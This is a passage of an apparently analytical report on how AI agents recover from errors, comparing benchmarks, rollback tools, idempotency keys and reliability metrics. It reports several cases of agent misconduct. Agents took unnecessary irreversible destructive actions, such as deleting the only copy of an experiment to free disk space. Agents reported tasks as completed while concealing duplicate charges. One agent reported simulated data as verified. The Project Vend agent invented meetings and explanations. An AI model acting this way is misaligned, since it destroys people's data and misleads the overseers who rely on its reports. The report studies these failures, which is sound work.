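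Some of the percentages also seem to be based on very few cases. Kimi-K3's rates at the two latest starting points, 23.1% and 9.1%, match 3 successes in 13 cases and 1 in 11. If the samples were that small, the drop between the two points could easily be due to chance.

The rates in CUA-Recovery would understate how often agents recover in ordinary use even with large samples, because every starting point comes from a run that had already failed. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy and half are hard, and the agent recovers from 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. In ordinary use, it recovers from 42.5% of its errors. Out of 200 errors, 115 lead to failure, and 95 of those are hard. If the agent gets another attempt at these 115, it recovers from only 18% of them, and even with three attempts it recovers from 29%.

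When it started from scratch, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the original desktop tasks in at least one of three attempts, more than three times its best recovery rate. Some of that difference comes from task length, because Hu and colleagues built their test by joining several of the original tasks into longer ones, with a median of three tasks in each.

*Lost in Recovery* measures recovery by starting from successful runs rather than failed ones. Bang and colleagues stopped a successful run partway, prompted the agent's model to go off course deliberately, and then let the agent continue with its normal instructions. They counted the agent as recovered if it restored the state from before the error. To meet this standard, the screen had to match the earlier one almost exactly, and replaying the rest of the original actions had to complete the task.

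With at most two steps to recover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18% and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in 12%. With up to ten steps, the rates fell to 6%, 5% and 5%. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, never exceeded 2%. Bang and colleagues conclude that more steps do not solve the problem.

Surprisingly, the recovery rate falls when the agent has more time, probably because the test checks the state at the end of the allowed time. An agent that undoes its error in the first step and then continues the task will have moved past the earlier state by the tenth step, so the test can record a failure.

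The test also fails agents that repair an error without going back. An agent that has opened the wrong menu, for example, can often open the right one directly. The rates therefore measure how often agents return to an earlier state without being asked, which is only one way to recover.

### What explains the spread

The table below compares the studies. It includes the figures from Duan and colleagues discussed earlier, who recorded 725 recoveries from 1,403 errors.

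| Study | Agents | What counts as recovery | How the agent can discover the error | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | five 2026 models | the failed goal passes one of the next seven checks | the environment reports it | 88% in the smallest tasks, 73% in the largest |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | mostly 2025 models | the run solves the task | tests and error messages | 72% |
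| Duan and colleagues | desktop and web agents | the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone | mostly by looking at the screen | 52% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | mostly 2025 models | the run solves the task | terminal output, often without a test | 19% |
| Li and Cai, per step | Qwen3-8B | the agent later corrects the erroneous step | tool results and user replies | 19% |
| Li and Cai, per run | Qwen3-8B | the agent corrects every error in the run | tool results and user replies | 14% |
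| Hu and colleagues | six models, up to GPT 5.5 | one of three attempts completes a task that the agent had failed | often no clear sign until the end | 0–26% |
| *Lost in Recovery* | five models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | the agent restores the earlier state | by looking at the screen | 1–27% |

The definition of recovery alone can change the rate severalfold. For Qwen3-8B's runs in τ²-bench, the rate is 17% per erroneous step and 3% per run. Rahman and colleagues count a run with an error as recovered if it still solves the task. Under that definition, the results of Liu and colleagues also look much less exceptional. For runs with an early failed check, the rate is 71% in the smallest tasks and 27% in the largest, close to the 72% and 19% in TRAVERSE.

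Recovery also depends on the model. Under the same rules in CUA-Recovery, GPT 5.5 reached 25.5%, while Qwen3.5-35B never exceeded 1.2%. Each agent resumed its own failures, and a stronger agent fails mainly on harder problems, so the difference in ability may be larger than these figures suggest.

The effect of feedback is harder to isolate. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software engineering and computer use to the tests and error messages that software engineering agents receive. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ, and their difficulty may explain some of the gap. In *SkillHorizon*, agents received explicit reports of failed checks in tasks of every size, but their recovery rate still fell by 15 points as the tasks grew.

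These rates describe what the agent does by itself. Users can also try to reverse an agent's mistakes with functions in the harness, such as an undo command. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examines 128 public reports of recovery functions in real use, of which 45 describe a failure and 54 a partial success. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. People are probably more likely to write about a failed undo than a successful one, so these counts can't be used as a failure rate.

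### Running a shop for months

Agents can work for much longer in simulated businesses than in most of these tests. The first version of Vending-Bench, in 2025, reported that derailed agents "rarely recover", but the models Andon Labs tested are now well out of date.

Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and ranks models by the money they have at the end. Leading models in early 2026 started with $500 and finished with several thousand dollars on average. That average would be hard to reach if most runs broke down permanently in the first few months, so such breakdowns must have become less common.

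The balance does not show whether agents recover better or make fewer errors. An agent that wastes $300 on unsuitable stock and earns it back can end with the same balance as one that never made the mistake. Averages can also hide a breakdown in a single run. Five runs that average $4,800 might all have ended near that figure, or four might have ended at $6,000 and one at zero. To measure recovery, an analyst would need the dates when each error began and ended in each run. Daily balances would not be enough, because a sensible purchase of new stock also makes the balance fall.

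Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of the best-documented and oddest recoveries, by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that managed a small shop in the company's office. On March 31, 2025, the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, which helped to run the experiment. By the next morning, it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

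The agent then realised it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic did not know exactly why the episode started or how the agent recovered.

An annotator would record a recovery on April 1 only if they judged the agent by its next actions and not by its beliefs. The agent had replaced one false story with another, which was still in its notes when it returned to work.

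## What makes an error terminal, and what helps agents recover?

An AI agent fails permanently less often if it makes fewer errors (*q* in the three-state model), corrects more of them (*r*), or makes fewer terminal errors (*b*). Few remedies affect only one of these. An automatic retry, for example, corrects some errors and makes others irreversible.

### Where errors begin

Most errors behind failed runs start early and come from the agent's decisions or beliefs. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 25, an agent made something up, such as a search result it had never seen or a placeholder that it passed to a tool as a real value.

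Faulty actions are easier to see than reasoning and planning errors, but they often come later. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all. A model judge attributed about two thirds of the faulty actions to an earlier mistake. A harness that rejects invalid commands would therefore make the log look cleaner but leave many of the original errors in place.

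### Evidence that agents ignored

To correct an error, an agent needs some sign that something is wrong and has to act on it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in the log before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

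A language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. Contrary evidence is also easier to recognise in a finished run than while the agent is working.

The sample also contains only failed runs, which makes agents look worse at using evidence than they are. If agents acted on such evidence in half of all runs, and 88% of those runs succeeded compared with 12% of the others, they would still have ignored it in 88% of the failed runs.

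Agents are much more likely to notice an error when it produces an error message. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment that injected faults into agents' tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that agents usually noticed a first mistake only after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven.

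However, noticing the mistake made little difference to the outcome. In software engineering, agents solved the task in 76% of runs with a first mistake, whether or not they noticed it. In computer use, they solved it in 18% of such runs when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they didn't. Combining the two areas makes noticing appear harmful, because agents notice more mistakes in computer use, where they recover less often anyway. These comparisons are observational, and agents may mostly notice the more serious mistakes. But an agent that knows something is wrong still has to work out what it is and how to fix it.

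A second model could look for the evidence that the first one ignored. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that an independent reviewer like this could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, more than any other safeguard. Nobody reran the agents with one, and 74% is probably too high, because even the best model judges in TRAVERSE located the first mistake in fewer than a third of the long runs.

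### Going back to a checkpoint

An agent can return to a point before the error instead of repairing the damage step by step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the language model makes a decision. An agent that thinks it is stuck can call a rewind function, which lists the earlier checkpoints with a summary of what followed each one. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which hypotheses were wrong.

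The software then restores the files and the context, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It copies the steps before the checkpoint from the log without running them again, so it doesn't repeat their effects. But it restores only files in the workspace and can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. In the renamed-account run, a rewind would not have corrected the false name in the company's directory.

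Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of requirements. After each submission, the agent receives a description of the first unmet requirement and can try again. A run ends when the work meets every requirement, or when five submissions in a row fail first on the same requirement.

Without any recovery software, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. With AgentRewind, both models ended with a higher success rate and met more of the requirements than with any of three alternatives. Agents that used one alternative, carrying on from the current state, stopped improving earliest. Another alternative was to restart from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts. Since agents had notes under both this method and AgentRewind, AgentRewind's advantage over restarting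 probably came partly from keeping the sound early part of the run.

The third alternative used a separate model to block unsafe actions before the agent could carry them out. With GPT-5.4, this did markedly worse than carrying on, and with GPT-5.4 mini it did about the same. Trying to prevent errors can evidently make results worse, perhaps because the separate model also blocks useful actions.

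MettleBench makes recovery easier than it often is in practice, because it gives the agent feedback showing that its work is wrong and which requirement failed. Without such feedback, an agent must first realise that it should go back. The agents in CUA-Recovery received no warning and rarely realised this.

Reports from real use are also much less encouraging. At most 29 of the 128 public reports in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (23%) describe a full recovery. But a recovery function that works in 90% of cases could produce that share if users were about 30 times as likely to report a problem as a success. There could also be bias in the other direction, since users can't report damage they never noticed. The reports are more useful for learning how recovery fails than how often. Several of the problems they describe, such as the loss of a user's own edits, would not arise in a benchmark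 where only the agent changes the workspace.

If a task has no lasting effects outside the agent's workspace, an operator can also avoid the need for recovery by running the task several times and keeping the best result. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model that estimates whether a run is correct, and used it to choose among several runs of each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% without any agent recovering from an error. If an agent sends emails or makes payments, though, those from the discarded runs would still have gone out.

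### When the agent would make the same mistake again

A rollback works if the agent does something different the second time. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that the agent shared with others.

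Suppose an agent has to find a city's population in 2020 but plans to use the 2010 census. It looks up the wrong table, calculates a growth rate from it and writes a report. Going back to just before the calculation leaves the wrong table in the context, and going back to just before the lookup leaves the wrong plan. Even if the harness goes back to before the plan, the same model gets the same question and may well misread it in the same way.

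The chance of repeating the mistake therefore matters more than the number of attempts. An agent that repeats it 95% of the time has only a 40% chance of avoiding it at least once in ten rewinds. If something in the restored context lowers the repeat rate to 50%, three rewinds give the agent an 88% chance.

AgentRewind's notes are meant to provide such a change. An agent that returns with the note "the 2010 figures failed the check" has information it lacked the first time. The count of 35 runs applies to a plain restore, so it may understate what a rewind with notes could achieve. But a note helps only if the agent has found out what was wrong, and most agents in these failed runs never did.

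Some faults can't be fixed by returning to a checkpoint. In ten of the 95 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. None of the team's earlier states contained the correct task, so somebody would have had to go back to the original request.

### Irreversible damage in successful runs

An error becomes terminal most directly when the agent takes an action that nobody can undo. Rahman and colleagues used a model to check all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that solved the task. It found 65, which mostly involved overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. It rated 75% of them as irreversible and all of them as unnecessary for the task. In 97% of cases, the agent acknowledged no risk.

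In one run, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It made room by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the run as solved. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible destructive action, depending on which of two model judges assessed them. The success rate does not distinguish these runs, about 1% of the total at most, from other solved runs.

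Step-by-step labels often miss this damage as well. Human annotators had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because their definition of an error covered only steps that lead away from a solution. Deleting someone's experiment can bring the agent closer to finishing its own task. A three-state model fitted to these labels would count such a run as sound throughout. To include this kind of damage, a model needs an absorbing state defined by what happens to the environment as well as by whether the agent can still complete the task.

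### How a retry can make an error final

A retry can turn a harmless misunderstanding into permanent damage. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but its reply gets lost, and the agent sees only a timeout. At this point the customer's account is correct, and the only problem is that the agent doesn't know whether the charge went through. If the agent assumes the request failed and sends it again, the customer pays twice, and even a refund doesn't erase the second charge.

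The agent cannot tell from a timeout what happened to its request, and the right response depends on exactly that.

| What happened to the request | What the agent sees | Result of retrying at once | Result of checking, then retrying if the effect is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never carried it out | timeout | correct | correct |
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | timeout | duplicate | correct |
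| The service is still working on it | timeout | duplicate | duplicate, if the check comes too early |

In a fourth fault, the network delivers the request twice and the service carries out both copies, but the agent sees only an ordinary success.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a sandbox called LIMBO, which simulates six services and records every action that took effect. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply had been lost, 56% when the request was still in progress, and 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

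Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem if the possible delay has no known limit. The service might never carry out the request, or it might do so after a long delay, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed action becomes visible. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request at some point. If the delay in the second case is long enough, the agent will resend the request there too and cause a duplicate.

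Even so, the models differed when the request was still in progress. GPT-6 Astra duplicated an action in 25% of these runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. An agent can avoid the duplicate by asking a person or reporting that the outcome is uncertain, but this leaves the task unfinished for the time being.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a lost reply by running each workflow in pairs, once normally and once with the reply lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the paired run with a lost reply succeeded without a duplicate only 46.7% of the time. With the simplest recovery method, retrying after any error, 53% of the runs with a lost reply produced a duplicate.

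This figure and Li's 0.5% measure different things. In UndoBench, the harness automatically repeated a failed call up to three times, whereas Li let the models choose how to respond. When Li added a similar automatic retry, every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model received the error, and the share of runs without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested in both studies, caused duplicates in 14% of Li's runs with faults that a check could resolve and in 66% of the UndoBench runs with automatic retries. The tasks differ, but the retry rule probably explains much of the gap.

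The danger of a retry also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments in four workflows, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table shows the recovery rate among pairs whose normal run succeeded.

| When the fault occurs | Retry at once | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changes anything | 77% | 77% |
| When the change is partly complete | 0% | 26% |
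| After the change, when the reply gets lost | 43% | 75% |

Checking first always worked in one workflow, a cloud deployment, and never in the other three, so the 26% comes entirely from that deployment. In one of the other three, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked all further changes to a code repository, and the recovery method had no step for removing it.

A recovery attempt can therefore raise both *r* and *b*. Suppose an error has a 5% chance of becoming final at each step, whatever the agent does, and an attempt to fix it works half the time. In the second row below, each attempt also has a 10% chance of making the error final.

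| Share of errors that become final | Attempt at half the steps | Attempt at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts do no harm | 17% | 9% |
| Attempts can make the error final | 29% | 23% |

Attempting recovery more often helps in both rows, but an agent that makes risky attempts at every step still fails to recover from more errors than one that makes safe attempts half as often.

### Making repeats harmless

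Software engineers have long prevented duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The agent can then retry any number of times without knowing what happened to the first request.

In the standard version of LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of request that needed such protection accepted a key. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, although nobody had told them to. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or created a new key for the retry.

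Sah and colleagues found a similar effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from 33% of lost replies when only some services honoured the keys, and from 97%, with no duplicates, when all of them did. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

Waiting before the check is a good substitute for keys only if delays are short and predictable. When every delayed request in LIMBO took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour prevented duplicates in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, 94% of runs had no duplicates and the average run took a minute and a half.

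An operator usually can't add keys to someone else's service. Agents can still ask a person, and they did so most readily when they had no way to check. The six strongest models duplicated 13% of requests when the service gave them no way to check, compared with 28% to 31% when it did. They usually asked a simulated operator when they couldn't check, and otherwise relied on a check that could miss a request still in progress. The simulated operator always knew the truth, whereas a real one might know less or take longer to answer.

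Clear instructions also reduced duplicates. Each task in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking the agent to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

People can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An unreported second charge may stay in place until a customer complains, when it could be much harder to correct.

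Returning to a checkpoint can also cause duplicates. If the agent pays a bill and then returns to a point before the payment, the restored context contains no record of it. Wang and colleagues cite demonstrations in which restored agents paid twice. A key may not prevent this if the harness derives it from the text of the request, because the model may word the request differently the second time. Cordon, one system they describe, avoids some of these problems by holding outgoing actions until it has checked them together. Held actions don't need to be undone, but the delay makes this approach unsuitable for work that depends on an immediate reply.

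### Remedies that rescue some runs and ruin others

The experiments with keys are causal tests, because the researchers changed the services and kept the tasks and faults the same. Ordinary logs aren't enough to tell whether an intervention helps, because a harness intervenes mostly in runs that are going badly. Those runs may fail more often than others even if the intervention helps.

An average gain can also hide harm to individual runs. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others, and that a program that decided when to intervene raised the success rate. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, an intervention saves 15 that would have failed and ruins 10 that would have succeeded. Using it in every run adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, while using it only where it helps would add 15.

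Li observed such harm from a safeguard that promised a check before any repeated request. In runs with a request still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help 12% of the time without the safeguard but only 3% with it. With the safeguard, it mostly tried again, apparently relying on the promised check. The check could not detect requests in progress either, and the duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The same safeguard helped a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which had often retried without checking. The share of its runs with neither duplicates nor missing work rose from 59% to 76%.

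To find out which runs an intervention helps, a researcher has to continue the agent from the same state several times with the intervention and several times without it. The repeats are needed because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same state. The researcher can then estimate how much the intervention changes the chance of success from that state, and whether the harness could have used any signal available at the time to trigger it.

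## How should recovery enter a reliability estimate?

A reliability estimate can account for recovery through several measures, which can rank the same two agents differently. Someone who asks an agent to make a single payment cares about its first error, while someone who leaves an agent running for a week may care more about whether it is still working at the end.

### Two agents over 1,000 steps

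Suppose an operator has to choose between two agents, A and B, for runs of 1,000 steps. Agent A works soundly for 100 steps on average before it makes an error. One percent of its errors are terminal, and it takes 50 steps on average to recover from the rest. Agent B works soundly for 30 steps on average before it makes an error. Five percent of its errors are terminal, but it takes only 2 steps on average to recover from the rest.

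In the three-state model, the probability of an error at each sound step, *q*, is 1/100 for A and 1/30 for B. An error episode ends at each step with probability *r* + *b*, which is 1/50 for A and 1/2 for B. The probability that it ends in terminal failure at that step, *b*, is 0.0002 for A and 0.025 for B. If both agents start sound, the model gives these results.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Who needs it |
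|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sound steps before the first error | 100 | 30 | a user who can't accept even one error |
| Probability of terminal failure by step 1,000 | 6% | 79% | a user with a deadline and no time to start again |
| Availability while running | 67% | 94% | an operator who can quickly replace a failed run |
| Sound share of all 1,000 planned steps | 66% | 47% | an operator who can't replace a failed run |
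| Mean steps to recover | 50 | 2 | people who depend on the agent's work as it proceeds |
| Average number of errors per run | 6.6 | 15.8 | a reviewer who has to look into each error |

Availability is the share of time that a system spends in working order. For a run that has not failed for good, it is the average length of a sound stretch divided by the average length of a sound stretch and an error episode together, which is 100/150 for agent A and 30/32 for agent B. Agent B does well on this measure because its terminal failures aren't counted. Agent A is ahead once the steps lost to terminal failure are included.

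Which agent does more sound work also depends on the run's planned length. For lengths between about 15 and 430 steps, B completes more sound steps on average, because it spends little time in error and most of its runs are still going. For longer runs, A completes more.

An operator who can replace failed runs may still prefer B for long work. On average, A lasts 15,000 steps before a terminal failure, with 10,000 spent in sound work, while B lasts 640, with 600 spent in sound work. If a new run could take over immediately without losing any work, A would spend 67% of its time in sound work over the long run, and B would spend 94%. B's share remains higher as long as each replacement takes less than about 277 steps.

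Mean recovery time can mislead when it is averaged only over completed recoveries, because it leaves out the errors that the agent never corrects. For example, an agent that fixes half its errors in one step and never fixes the rest has a mean recovery time of one step. It is safer to report the share of all errors that the agent recovers from within, say, 5, 20 and 100 steps.

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery to multi-agent systems. The adapted measure covers the time needed to detect that the agents' reasoning has drifted and to restore coherent work. The paper also defines a mean time between failures and derives bounds that link slow recovery to lost uptime. Its test used simulated drift, so it shows that an evaluator can calculate these measures but not how quickly agents recover from their own errors.

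### Putting a price on errors

Expected loss combines several of these measures by assigning a cost to each state and to each move between states:

expected loss = sum of (cost per step in a state × expected steps in that state) + sum of (cost of a move × expected number of such moves).

Over 1,000 planned steps, A is in error for an average of 313 steps and B for 32. In the table, the penalty for one step in error is fixed at 1 and the other penalties vary. The penalty for a terminal failure includes the work lost afterwards.

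| Cost of each new error | Cost of a terminal failure | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 319 | 111 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 375 | 823 |
| 25 | 100 | 483 | 507 |

If errors do no harm beyond the time spent in them, B does less harm overall until a terminal failure is about as harmful as 390 steps in error. In the last row, every error also does some immediate harm, such as sending a customer a wrong message. B makes more errors, so this puts A slightly ahead even though terminal failures do little harm in that row.

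No single figure therefore ranks A and B for every use. Expected loss comes closest, but it ranks them only after the user has assigned a loss to each outcome, and users can reasonably assign different losses.

An average loss also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An agent that loses $100 in every run has the same expected loss as one that loses $100,000 in one run in a thousand. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, but they warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A user who could not survive the largest loss needs to know the probability of that loss as well as the average.

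Costs should also include human work. Wang and colleagues recommend dividing the total cost of all runs, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. They cite an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target.

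### What repeated success measures

The best-known reliability measure for agents is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

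C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With four successes in five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes. The corresponding pass@2 is 1, since every pair contains at least one success.

The two measures can differ greatly for recent models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 tasks from business workflows and ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth by average success rate, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%.

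GPT-6 Astra's two figures are close together because its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about once in 50,000 tries. So it must complete many of the tasks almost every time and often fail the others.

Since pass^k is an average, it can stay the same while an agent gets better at some tasks and worse at others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated attempts task by task.

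Recovery helps an agent's pass^k because a run with a repaired error can still succeed, but pass^k doesn't show how much that success depended on recovery. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives pass@k, pass^k and the probability of success by each step from the distribution of the time at which a run succeeds. If one agent works without error and another repairs ten errors but finishes at the same step, they have the same values on all three measures.

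The ranking of agents by pass^k can also reverse as runs get longer. Suppose a run counts as a pass if the agent is in working order when the run stops. If runs stop at step 100, agent A passes 68% of them and agent B passes 80%. If the attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, pass^8 is about 5% for A and 17% for B. If runs stop at step 1,000, A passes 62% and B passes 20%, so A has the higher pass^8.

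### Does any of the Princeton metrics record recovery?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) proposed the most detailed set of reliability metrics for agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They defined twelve metrics in four groups and calculated them for 15 models on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times and also tested the agents with reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults.

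| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome across runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | accuracy with injected faults; accuracy with altered formats and interfaces; accuracy with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | calibration of the agent's stated confidence; ability of that confidence to separate successes from failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
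| Safety | share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations that occur |

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Their overall score is the average of the first three groups. They report safety separately, because averaging could hide rare but severe violations.

Several of the metrics are deliberately independent of success. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An earlier formula, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page, gives zero to any task with mixed results, because it divides the sample variance by *p*(1 − *p*) and that ratio exceeds 1 whenever outcomes differ. Rabanser and colleagues corrected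 a mistake in this calculation after an early version of the paper.

None of the twelve metrics counts recoveries within a run or measures how long they take. The closest is fault robustness, which is accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that completes 60% of tasks normally and 57% with faults scores 0.95, but the score doesn't show whether the agent repaired the faults, worked around them or rarely encountered any.

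Agents may have met few faults in this test. The test software interferes with 20% of calls to tools and services. In the published pseudocode, the software itself retries each affected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent receives a fault in about 2% of all calls. A run with 20 calls has roughly a one in three chance of containing a fault.

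The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* states that agents "handle genuine technical failures gracefully", and most models did score near the maximum for fault robustness. But if the software worked as the pseudocode describes, its own retries resolved almost nine in ten of the injected faults before the agent could respond to them.

Some of the other metrics can even penalise recovery. If an agent completes a task cleanly in one run but makes and repairs an error in the next, its actions differ between runs, which lowers its scores for consistent actions and probably also for consistent use of resources. Recovery appears explicitly only in the instructions for the model that rates error severity. That model is told to note whether the agent recovered, which may lead to a milder rating, but no metric reports recovery itself.

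Rabanser and colleagues left out availability and maintainability, which includes the mean time to repair, because they regard these as properties of the infrastructure that runs the model. This is reasonable for a server outage but less convincing for an agent stuck on a false belief, since how long it stays stuck depends on what it does next. They do list recovery and a definition of "survival" for long sessions among the open research questions.

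Pan and colleagues include recoverability as a separate dimension of reliability. They propose measuring the time to detect a failure, the time to recover from it and how often rollbacks succeed. But they give no such measurements for AI agents.

### The case for keeping first-failure measures

First-failure measures are much easier to estimate than measures that account for recovery. If an analyst has observed 100 errors by agent A, they can estimate the mean time to an error to within about 20%. But only one of those errors is likely to be terminal, and if exactly one is, the 95% interval for the share of terminal errors runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The probability that A survives to step 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. To narrow that range, the analyst would need to observe many more errors and follow each one until the agent either recovered or failed terminally.

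Simpler measures also need fewer labels. Recording whether a run passed or failed requires no step labels, and measuring the time to the first error requires one per run. A recovery measure requires the start and end of every error episode, which are hard to locate even with the best model judges.

Still, bad labels can distort the time to the first error. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, A's average time to its first recorded error falls from 100 steps to 34, and B's falls from 30 to 19. The gap shrinks from 70 steps to 15. A final pass or fail from a good automatic test is therefore often the most dependable figure available.

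For some work, the first error is the right thing to measure. An agent that sends a patient's records to the wrong person can't take them back. In a ten-step task where any error would do irreversible harm, A makes no errors 90% of the time and B 71% of the time, and B's quick recovery doesn't make up the difference.

A first-failure estimate is cautious when a user judges a single agent. A run without errors can't have failed terminally, so the probability of avoiding terminal failure is at least as high as the probability of avoiding every error. This caution doesn't help a user choose between agents, because the agent that makes errors in fewer runs may still fail terminally in more of them.

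### The case for measuring recovery, and what it can hide

In long runs, first-error figures barely distinguish agents. The chance that A makes no error in 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000, and B's is smaller still. A curve of time to first error would fall to near zero for both agents long before the end, although 94% of A's runs and 21% of B's finish without failing for good.

Recovery measures also help developers decide what to improve. Agent A's main weakness is slow recovery, and halving its recovery time would raise its availability from 67% to 80%. Faster recovery would hardly help agent B, which already recovers in two steps. Halving the share of B's errors that are terminal would raise its chance of surviving to step 1,000 from 21% to 46%. A developer who knew only the times of the first errors would probably try to prevent errors in both agents.

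The main objection to crediting recovery is that it can hide harm done during an error. Agent A spends about 50 steps in each error episode, during which it could place orders, send messages or overwrite files. If it then recovers, an availability figure counts only the lost time. Even a successful run can include irreversible damage, as when an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

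A recovery rate is also easy to inflate. An agent that corrects 5 of its 10 errors has a recovery rate of 50%. If it also makes 90 trivial mistakes and fixes each one immediately, the rate rises to 95%, even though the same 5 errors remain uncorrected. Evaluators should therefore always report the total number of errors and the number left uncorrected alongside the recovery rate.

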